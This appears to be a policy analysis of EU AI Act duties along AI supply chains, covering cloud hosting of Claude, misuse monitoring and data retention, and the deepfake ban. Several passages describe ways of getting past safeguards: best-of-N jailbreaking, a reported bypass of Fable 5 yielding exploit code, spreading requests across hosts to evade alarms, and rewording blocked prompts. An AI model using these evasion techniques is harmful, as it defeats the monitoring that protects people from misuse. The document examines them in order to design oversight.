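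A cloud reseller creates a similar problem because, as Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, the vendor has a contract with the cloud but perhaps none with the developer. The wording of Article 25(4) suggests a separate agreement with each supplier. Schnurr considers this impractical for long supply chains and recommends that the vendor make agreements only with its direct suppliers, which would then get what they need from their own suppliers. A supplier without a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have no duty under Article 25(4). Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their own marketing invited such uses.

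Under this proposal, cloud A would have to sign an agreement with the vendor, but Anthropic would not. This is workable, but the vendor's access to information would depend on a contract between the cloud and Anthropic that the vendor has probably never seen. Article 25(4) barely addresses such contracts. Microsoft was among the companies that gave Schnurr's project support or input.

In Schnurr's reading, the vendor may request only what is necessary for a specific duty, and it may ask more about a component the more that component affects the system's risks. The vendor could ask cloud A about numerical precision and filters, which affect accuracy, but probably not for the weights. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could verify sensitive information, such as details of security flaws, and give the vendor only its conclusion.

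### How the customer can become the provider

The retailer can take over the vendor's role, perhaps without meaning to. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name on the system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
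- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It does not have these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

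The rule about purpose matters most for general-purpose assistants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses an assistant and builds a tool on it to filter CVs, which makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if it gives the assistant to all its staff and some in human resources use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. If such use were enough, many ordinary employers would become providers.

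The seller of the assistant may have duties too. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

The choice of cloud can also change who the provider is. Suppose the vendor lets customers run the tool through their own cloud accounts, and the retailer chooses cloud B. The retailer has then made the change, and if it is a substantial modification, the retailer becomes the provider.

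### When a change calls for a new assessment

Under the Act, a system that is substantially modified after it goes on the market counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

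Schnurr traces this idea to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. As a rule of thumb, a modification is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and calls for new protective measures. The manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

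Many changes to a recruitment tool fall between these descriptions. Schnurr thinks a retailer probably makes a substantial modification if it starts using the tool for internal promotions and adds analysis of video recordings. The case is less clear if the retailer only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provided. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject. Schnurr proposes that they cover changes to the model, the surrounding system, safeguards such as filters, and the arrangements for human oversight.

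### Moving from cloud A to cloud B

The Act does not say whether a cloud's serving software is part of what the vendor assessed. The software should count wherever a test result depended on it. The vendor measured the accuracy of answers that cloud A produced from the weights, at a certain precision and with certain filters, not of the weights alone. The same reasoning applies to the other things that change with the host.

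| What may differ on cloud B | Requirements affected | What the vendor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software, including precision and output limits | Accuracy and consistency | Repeat the accuracy tests, overall and for each group of applicants |
| Filters | Robustness and risk management | Count the blocked applications in each group and check how the tool handles them |
| Retention of prompts and answers | Record-keeping, monitoring after sale, security | Check that its own logs can explain a past ranking, and review who can read stored data |
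| Update schedule | Consistency over the system's life | Check whether it can fix the version and how much notice it will get |

Filters are easy to overlook. An application that mentions volunteering at a rape crisis centre might trigger a filter for sexual content. If the tool gives blocked applications no score, that applicant falls to the bottom of the list, and an accuracy test that skipped blocked applications would miss the problem. But the vendor does not need to retest the screen where the retailer's staff can overrule a ranking, as long as the move does not affect it.

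A vendor needs to compare clouds case by case, not only by average accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that it sends the same 2,000 past applications through both clouds and compares the tool's shortlisting decisions with those of a panel of recruiters. The tool agrees with the panel on 1,800 applications (90%) using cloud A and 1,760 (88%) using cloud B. On 70 applications it agrees with the panel only when using cloud A, and on 30 only when using cloud B. If the clouds were equally good, each of these 100 cases would be like a coin toss, and about 50 would favor cloud A, with a standard deviation of 5. The actual figure of 70 is four standard deviations above that, so cloud B is almost certainly worse on this kind of application.

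If the 100 cases had split evenly, average accuracy would have been the same even though every one of those applicants got a different result. The vendor should also run the test twice on cloud A, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

If cloud B meets the thresholds in the original assessment and creates no new risk, the move looks like maintenance. The vendor should record the tests, update the technical documentation and make an Article 25(4) agreement with cloud B. If accuracy falls below the declared level, or a filter puts some applicants at a disadvantage, the move affects compliance, and the vendor must fix the problem before moving. If the fix makes the tool materially different from the one originally assessed, the vendor should carry out a new conformity assessment.

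The vendor can avoid much of this uncertainty by planning ahead, since a change that the initial assessment foresaw is not a substantial modification. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. The vendor could test both clouds at the start, or specify the tests that any new host must pass. Merely stating that the host may change should not be enough, because that doesn't assess the effects. If cloud B is the backup for outages on cloud A, the vendor needs to test cloud B before the first outage.

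A tool on the market before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a new host would count as a significant change, though a new model is more likely to count.

### When the model changes without notice

Suppose the vendor stays on cloud A, but the model behind the name changes. The developer might replace it with a newer version, or the cloud might compress the weights or adjust a filter. Schnurr also describes companies that test updated models on randomly selected users. Such changes could affect applicants as much as a move to cloud B would, but the vendor has made no decision that would prompt it to run tests.

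When the developer updates its model, the vendor probably remains the provider of the recruitment tool, because the developer has modified only its own model. The vendor therefore has to keep the tool's performance consistent through changes that other companies make. Read literally, Article 25(1) might instead make the developer the tool's provider, as a third party that has modified a high-risk system already on the market. The developer would then become the provider of every high-risk system the update substantially modified, including systems it had never heard of.

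The Act does little to ensure that the vendor learns of these changes. The developer must keep the Annex XII documents up to date, but a vendor can easily miss a revision posted on a website. Schnurr finds that the Act largely leaves open how companies in the supply chain should notify each other of modifications.

The vendor's best protection is a contract that gives it a fixed, dated version of the model and notice before that version changes or disappears. The vendor should also run a few hundred reference applications through the tool every night and compare the rankings with earlier ones, which would catch changes the cloud provider did not announce. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on plans for monitoring systems after sale. Vendors will then have three months before the duties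 begin.

Once the vendor detects an update, it has to check whether it planned for such a change in its assessment and whether the tool still passes. A new model version is harder to plan for than a new host, because its behaviour could differ in almost any respect. Article 43(4) exempts changes that a provider determined in advance for a system that continues to learn after sale. A supplier replacing one model with another does not fit that description well, and Schnurr treats the question as open.

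Small updates may also add up to a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require periodic checks for this, though they would add to the cost of compliance.

### Whether a conforming model should make a conforming tool

A vendor might propose a simpler rule: if the developer has met its duties for the model, the parts of the tool that depend on the model count as conforming, whichever cloud runs it. This would avoid much duplicated testing, but the argument depends on several doubtful premises.

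A developer can comply with the model rules without showing that its model conforms to the requirements relevant to a system built on it. Those rules require no conformity assessment, and a developer could meet all of them with a model that ranks job applicants badly.

The vendor must also be using the same model that the developer tested. Two models with the same name may differ, because a cloud may run an older version, round the weights or add a filter. This is much less of a concern if the cloud identifies the exact version and discloses how it runs the model.

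Even then, the developer's tests would have to cover the vendor's purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone puts the model into a particular system and setting. Their argument is about AI agents, but it also applies to a tool that ranks applicants against one retailer's requirements. A general bias test is useful evidence, but it reveals little about how the model treats a gap in employment when the vendor has instructed it to value reliability.

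Finally, the proposal assumes that combining sound components creates no new risk. Schnurr offers a counterexample from a hospital. One system estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it, because its maker validated it with the old estimates. A recruitment tool could fail in the same way if a better model gave higher scores and the retailer kept its old cut-off.

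The rule therefore fails, but the vendor can still rely on some of the developer's evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues think developers can address some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, more reliably than each downstream company can. If the vendor has the developer's test results for such a risk and cloud B runs the same version in the same way, repeating the tests would add little.

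EU lawmakers have also let conformity with one set of rules count under another. The amended AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, treats a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Lawmakers wrote no equivalent rule for systems built on a general-purpose model.

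### What the standards settle so far

Harmonised standards could specify how much of a developer's evidence vendors may use. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI systems, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its systems compliant. Under the Act, these include procedures for managing modifications, so the standard affects how the vendor organises its decision about cloud B. But a presumption of conformity for quality management does not extend to the tool's accuracy or robustness, and it cannot establish that a rented model is good enough for recruitment. For now, the vendor has to choose its own tests and thresholds and be ready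 to justify them.

The way the standards are written is in dispute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how standards bodies develop them. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's role in setting standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents. A similar concern applies here, because a standard that accepted a developer's general test results as proof would save developers and clouds a lot of work but leave the risks in the vendor's particular system untested.

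### Who checks the vendor's work

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems that other companies build on them. Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive authority over systems that come from the same company or group as their model, and over systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

| Recruitment tool | Supervisor of its provider |
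|---|---|
| An independent vendor builds it on Claude | National authority |
| Anthropic builds it on Claude | AI Office |
| Google builds it on Gemini | AI Office |
| Google switches the same tool to Claude | National authority |
| LinkedIn, a very large online platform, builds it into its site | AI Office, whichever model it uses |

The Future of Life Institute's text sets out exceptions to the rule for companies that develop both the model and the system. National authorities remain responsible for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, and for AI in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also remain responsible for certain systems that law enforcement bodies, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The European Union says these exceptions are needed to preserve specialised supervision. A bank that built a lending system on its own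 model would therefore still answer to its national financial supervisor.

The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If the retailer bought a recruitment tool from Anthropic, the AI Office would supervise Anthropic, while a national authority would supervise the retailer's use of the tool. If a national authority suspects a breach involving a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months saying whether it will.

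The same authority supervises the vendor's tool after it moves from cloud A to cloud B, but the move may make an investigation harder. If applicants complained, the national authority would start with the vendor, which might not know whether the fault lay in the model's weights or in cloud B's configuration. If the authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system without information related to the model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information. It is less clear whether this covers a cloud's filters and precision settings.

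## Who runs the model and who can see misuse

An authority investigating the recruitment tool would need to know which company runs the model on the cloud service the vendor uses, and the vendor's bill might mislead it. *Claude Fable 5*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, says that charges for that model appear under the model provider's name, although Amazon runs it on this route. Microsoft's customers pay for Claude on their Azure bill, although Anthropic runs it. The company running the model can normally read the traffic, so it has the best chance of noticing misuse, but contracts can give that access to another company or to nobody.

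### Five routes to Claude

Customers can use Claude through Anthropic's own API or through three clouds. Amazon's cloud, AWS, offers it in two ways. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from many developers, AWS runs the model and is the only company that processes the customer's data. On Claude Platform on AWS, customers sign in with AWS credentials, but Anthropic runs the service and both companies process the data. AWS's compliance certifications and audit reports don't cover Claude Platform on AWS. A bank that needs those reports will probably choose Bedrock, where AWS is better placed than Anthropic to notice misuse.

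Google hosts Claude on its Agent Platform, where it runs its own classifier for child sexual abuse images, separate from the safety filters that come with Anthropic's models, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. The classifier checks only the images in requests. Amazon's equivalent on Bedrock also checks images in answers, and Amazon may review a flagged image and report it to the authorities, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

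Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for using AI models, offers Claude either "Hosted on Azure" or "Hosted on Anthropic". The labels refer only to whose machines run the model. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both options as services that Anthropic operates. Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, run only on its own machines. With the Azure option, content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays in Azure storage for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores and identifiers go to Anthropic's systems.

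The table shows the usual arrangement for the newest models in late 2026. The last column is partly inferred from who runs each service and who holds the customer's account.

| Route | Host | Processes data | Filters | Reviews flagged content | Can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, or AWS through the account |
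| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Classifiers supplied for the model, plus AWS's image check | AWS | AWS, sometimes at Anthropic's request |
| Google's Agent Platform | Google | Google | Filters shipped with Claude, plus Google's image check | Unclear | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on Azure's or its own machines | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, or Microsoft through the account |
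| OpenAI's models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | A classifier that flags traffic, plus AWS's image check | AWS, by automated checks | AWS |

A cloud's view of misuse can depend on who developed the model. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. For Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days. On Microsoft's cloud, who runs the model depends on the developer. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* reports that Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models there, and that European companies therefore find them easier to approve than Claude.

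### Why Anthropic wanted thirty days of traffic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards so that Anthropic can sell it widely. Anthropic designated both "Covered Models", a category for models that are much more capable than earlier ones and more dangerous if misused. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rules for the category apply on every platform. The host must keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and automated systems check them for harmful content. Customers who had zero data retention could keep it only for older Claude models.

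The reason Anthropic gives in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

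1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt at misuse had a 0.5% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration, 500 attempts would have about a 92% chance of at least one success. A classifier that scores each request separately could therefore be right 99.5% of the time and still probably let at least one attempt through.

A host could catch this crude attack without storing any text, by counting how many requests it blocks from each account. Storing text matters more when each request looks harmless. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The operation is good evidence that such attacks happen, but weaker evidence for keeping everyone's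 prompts for 30 days, since Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days rather than a shorter period.

### What customers objected to

Until June, prompts sent to Claude on Bedrock stayed inside AWS. To use Fable 5, customers had to turn on a setting called `provider_data_share`, which allowed Amazon to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. AWS warned in its launch post that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary" and that Anthropic required data retention and human review.

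Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* that companies had paid for a neutral party between themselves and the model developers. He said Anthropic would now become a sub-processor, another company handling customers' data, so customers would have to amend contracts and review their legal basis for processing. Farris also feared that US authorities could demand the retained data under the CLOUD Act, a law on access to data held by American companies. Amazon is also American, so this risk was not entirely new for European customers.

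InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* collected similar complaints. A German user called the requirement a deal breaker. Another user had a contract that allowed AWS to process their health data, but no such contract with Anthropic. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that even Microsoft, which sells Fable 5 through Foundry, restricted its own staff's use of the model because of the retention rule.

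Farris was angriest about how Amazon introduced the change. Anyone with the right key could switch on sharing for a whole account with a single command, and security teams got no warning. The command could also be recorded in a log that many monitoring tools did not watch. Organisations could forbid sharing through a policy setting, but Amazon published the instructions only after the launch and did not announce them. In Amazon's defence, sharing was off by default, so a customer that did nothing shared nothing and could not use the model.

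Anthropic replied that it had never trained on business customers' data without permission and did not want the data for that purpose. It said it needed the data to connect events across sessions and accounts, for instance when someone had stolen a customer's credentials. It conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". This reply addresses the fear about training, but it does not help a hospital that the law bars from sending patient records to Anthropic.

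### The withdrawal in June

Customers lost access to the models altogether three days after the argument over retention began. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US export control directive suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. On Bedrock, it had to ask Amazon to revoke access. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces Amazon's status notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions.

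Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to the government learning of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

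The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and promised only that the clouds would follow as quickly as possible. Bedrock was partly working by the afternoon of 1 July in Japan. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) got an answer through a US connection, but requests through Bedrock's global connection failed, and a second Bedrock interface did not recognise the model. Amazon announced that the model was back on Bedrock, and by November Anthropic listed it as available on all three clouds.

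### How human review passed to Amazon

Over the summer, Amazon took over the human review that Anthropic required. AWS's terms help date the change. On 21 August they still described a transfer of customers' content to Anthropic for abuse detection, but AWS had removed that sentence by 2 September, according to the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic designated Fable 5.1 as a Covered Model on 31 August, and AWS began selling it the next day (AWS, 2026). According to a copy of Amazon's launch post in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, the new model requires a different setting, `aws_review`, under which AWS keeps the data for its own staff to review.

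AWS's *Data retention* now describes five settings:

| Setting | What it permits on Bedrock |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stores no prompts or answers |
| `default` | The model's own policy applies, and AWS may keep data to detect abuse |
| `aws_review` | AWS may also have its staff review the data, if the developer requires this |
| `provider_data_share` | Sharing with the developer, which Bedrock does not currently do, so in practice the same as `aws_review` |
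| `inherit` | The setting at the next level up applies |

The first four settings are ordered from strictest to most permissive, and each model has a minimum. A customer can choose a setting for a project or for its whole account in an AWS region. Bedrock uses the project's setting unless it is `inherit`, in which case Bedrock falls back to the account's setting and then to the model's default.

A bank could set its account to `none` and one project to `aws_review`. Staff in that project could use Fable 5.1, and AWS would keep their prompts for up to 30 days. Anyone else at the bank who tried to use the model would get an error. If the project also used Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, AWS would keep nothing from those requests, because that model does not require retention. If the bank lets Bedrock send requests to other regions, AWS stores the retained copy in the region that processed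 the request. A European bank would need to check where its requests are processed before telling its regulator where its data are.

Amazon's and Anthropic's documents do not fully agree on who reviews what. In June, AWS's *Data retention* said that AWS shared prompts with Anthropic, while Anthropic's help page said that data retained on Bedrock stayed in AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data in Amazon's storage. AWS now says that it does not share content "today", but this does not establish what happened to prompts sent in June.

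AWS and Anthropic still describe the arrangement differently in late 2026. AWS says that its own staff review content on Bedrock and that Anthropic does not receive it. Anthropic describes a small group of approved reviewers and a tamper-proof log of everything they open, but does not mention that the reviewers on Bedrock work for Amazon. Anthropic also requires data to be kept for at least 30 days, while AWS promises to keep it for up to 30 days, so only a period of exactly 30 days satisfies both. One AWS page limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, while another allows it on any request to these models. AWS's account of who reviews the content is more reliable, since AWS runs the system and changed its contract terms to match.

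### Zero retention, then Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Also on 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a compromise developed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Willing notes that OpenAI announced a comparable scheme in August, so Anthropic may have been responding to a competitor as well as to its customers.

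The system was not ready, so Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention in the meantime. On Bedrock, the offer lasts until 31 December 2026 and covers only internal use. Amazon runs the model, but Anthropic decides which customers are eligible. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives.

This interim arrangement is in tension with Anthropic's case for retention. Anthropic gave the theft of business customers' credentials as an example of misuse that is hard to detect without monitoring. Large banks are unlikely to plan cyberattacks, but a thief with a bank's credentials would benefit from the bank's exemption from monitoring.

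Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Pogorelec reports that its warnings, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or answers, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the stored conversations. The customer's security team can feed these cases into the software it already uses to monitor its network. The system is not yet available on Microsoft Foundry.

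Which company monitors for misuse depends on how the customer accesses the model. One bank quoted in Anthropic's announcement was pleased to keep custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". On Bedrock, or where Google manages the service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data never leave its environment, according to Pogorelec. Before an incident, the bank should find out which arrangement it has so that it knows which company to call.

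The design works well when the customer is the victim, as with stolen credentials or an agent that breaks into a system its user never mentioned. It works less well when the customer misuses the model deliberately, because the warnings go to that customer. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully who is eligible, and the classifiers remain in place. But a dishonest company that passed the eligibility check could learn from the warnings which of its activities the system had detected.

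### Whether duty should follow control

A common view is that whoever has control should be responsible for preventing misuse. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) give a version of this principle in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They recommend that an organisation take on a risk-management task if it has the information or capability to do something useful, or the opportunity to develop that capability, or if it has substantially more of these than others in the supply chain.

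The argument, applied to Claude, has three premises: the company that can act against misuse should do so, its ability to act depends on seeing the traffic, and contracts determine who sees the traffic.

The withdrawal in June supports the premise that the company able to act should act, because the duty fell on a company that could not carry it out precisely. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals but could not identify them, so it excluded everyone. The cloud providers could hardly have done better. Amazon, for example, may know that an account belongs to a bank in Frankfurt, but not the nationality of the employee using it.

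Ability alone does not show which company is responsible, though. If someone steals a bank clerk's credentials and misuses Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, AWS can suspend the account, Anthropic can ask AWS to do so, and the bank can cancel the credentials. Barrett and colleagues' principle helps here because it is comparative. The bank knows that the clerk is on holiday, so it can best judge whether the activity is suspicious. AWS is better placed to notice the same attack on twenty other customers. It therefore makes sense to assign duties task by task.

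A company may also be able to act but have no right to. AWS could store a hospital's prompts and have its staff read them, but privacy law may forbid this without a suitable contract, and none of the companies represents the patients' interest in the matter.

Only some safety work requires stored traffic. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 by testing the model, which does not require reading other people's prompts. Anthropic's remedy, the new classifier, checks each request as it arrives. But a company needs to see traffic over time to catch misuse spread over many requests, which is the kind Anthropic cited when it introduced retention.

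Even the host may see too little to detect that kind of misuse. Suppose each host's alarm goes off at 200 variations of a prompt. An attacker who sends 500 through one host will set it off, but an attacker who divides them evenly among Amazon, Google and Anthropic sends each about 167 and sets off none. Moving the review of Bedrock traffic from Anthropic to Amazon met the customers' objections but probably made such misuse harder to detect, because Anthropic no longer receives that content. AWS's documentation does not mention any arrangement for warning Anthropic about suspicious accounts. Such warnings need not contain customers' prompts, as the design of the Safety Case shows.

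Events on Bedrock are strong evidence that contracts decide who sees the traffic. Amazon hosted Fable 5 with the same weights from June to September, but a change of terms and settings in that period moved the right to review its traffic from Anthropic to Amazon. Privacy law also matters because it limits what the companies can agree to, and the host has the traffic unless it agrees to delete it or lock itself out. Within those limits, the companies negotiate who has control, and customers with enough bargaining power can take part.

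Companies that can negotiate about control can also negotiate their way out of duties, which is a problem for the principle that duty follows control. A cloud that promised never to look at its customers' prompts could market this as privacy, then argue that it could not have known about any misuse. It might even face less legal risk than a competitor that looked carefully and missed something.

Barrett and colleagues' wording answers part of this objection because it includes the opportunity to develop a capability. A cloud that could have monitored misuse at reasonable cost would have the duty even if it chose not to. What cost is reasonable is open to dispute, but Amazon set up its own human review for Fable models in under three months, so a cloud of similar size could not easily claim that this was beyond it. A small company that hosts open models might have a better excuse.

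The law can also impose a duty on a company regardless of what it sees, as the AI Act does for providers of models with systemic risk. A provider that agrees not to see how customers use its model still has that duty but has made it harder to fulfil. This gives the provider, but not a cloud that only resells the model, a reason to insist that the cloud monitor use.

A developer can make monitoring a condition of sale, as Anthropic did in June, when customers that refused data retention could not use Fable 5. This prevents evasion very effectively as long as competitors do the same. If one of them sells a similar model without the condition, customers who dislike monitoring can switch, and those with something to hide have the strongest reason to do so. A condition that one company sets voluntarily is therefore likely to weaken under competition, which is an argument for a common rule.

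Privacy can be a legitimate reason not to look for misuse, as when a bank keeps its customers' records away from Amazon's staff. A reasonable test is whether someone else who can act is looking instead. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards passes this test for stolen credentials, because automated systems examine the traffic and the bank's staff follow up on the warnings. The temporary zero retention fails it for attacks spread over many requests, unless the bank keeps and examines its own logs.

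## What counts as an adequate safeguard in law

When Anthropic, Amazon and their customers argued over data retention, no law specified which safeguards a service selling Claude must have. EU law is more specific about sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and a ban on AI systems that generate or manipulate them took effect under Article 5 of the AI Act on 2 December 2026. Whether a general image generator is legal now depends largely on its safeguards, so the ban is the clearest legal test so far of who must supply a safeguard and at which layer.

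The ban covers "nudifiers", the apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) attributes the largest wave of public attention to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In early 2026, Grok users made countless sexual images of real people, including children. The ban therefore also covers general image generators and chatbots, which companies had until 2 December to adapt.

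### What providers and deployers may not do

Article 5(1)(ba) concerns realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from a network of hotlines that get such material removed, notes that AI can produce it without starting from a photograph of a child. The recitals of the European Union's amending regulation include such wholly synthetic material. They exclude cartoonish depictions of adults, medical imaging with consent, and edits such as brightening an existing intimate picture.

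A provider breaks the ban by placing a system on the market, or putting it into service, in either of two situations:

- **Purpose.** Generating the material is what the provider intends the system for.
- **Missing safeguards.** The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome of the system, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

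Under the Act's definitions, reproduced with the ban in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. An app advertised as able to undress anyone in a photograph is therefore banned for its intended purpose, however good its filters. A provider may still offer a system for making sexual images of real people who consent, but recital 12 of the amending regulation calls for a reliable way to collect and prove that consent.

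The rule is narrower for deployers, who break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. If an advertising agency makes shampoo pictures with a generator that has no filters, the generator's provider may be in breach but the agency is not, even if a nude image appears by accident.

Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that the ban also applies to private individuals. This is doubtful, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home is more likely to fall under national criminal law, which the ban leaves in place.

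The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, more than double the maximum for breaching the model duties. The higher figure is the limit for most companies, but the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudifier site with annual sales of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, while a developer with annual sales of €10 billion would risk up to €700 million.

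National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. Individuals can complain to them or go straight to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency enforces the Act and has received more than 40 new posts for this work, Köver reports. In the United Kingdom, the police handle the supply of nudification tools under new offences, which the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) covers.

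### The measures in recital 12

Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could use. Only two of them change the weights.

| Measure | Where it sits | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Weights | Developer, or whoever trains the model further |
| Refusal training | Weights | Developer, or whoever trains the model further |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Around the model | Host or app maker |
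| Prompt guardrails at runtime | Around the model | Host or app maker |
| Content classification and filtering | Around the model | Host or app maker |
| Usage restrictions | Around the model | Whoever sells access |
| Abuse detection | Around the model | Host, or an app maker with its own logs |
| Notice and action | Around the model | Whoever deals with the public |

Data cleaning means removing images from the training set so the model never learns from them. Safe prompt design covers the standing instructions that an application adds to each request. Notice and action means that a victim has a channel to report an image and the company must respond. A filter that the developer ships with the weights still counts as a safeguard around the model rather than part of it, because whoever runs the files can leave the filter out.

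A provider need not adopt the whole list, and Article 5 does not require any safeguard to be in the weights, but the system as a whole must prevent the material. A developer that runs its own service could in principle comply with a model that would generate any image, as long as its filters blocked the prohibited ones, but a developer that gives the weights to strangers could not rely on filters in this way.

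Under recital 12, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must account for foreseeable ways around them, such as rewording a blocked prompt, unless these involve significant technical modification. Copying the market leaders may not be enough. Köver notes that users can get around OpenAI's and Google's blocks on requests to show a person naked.

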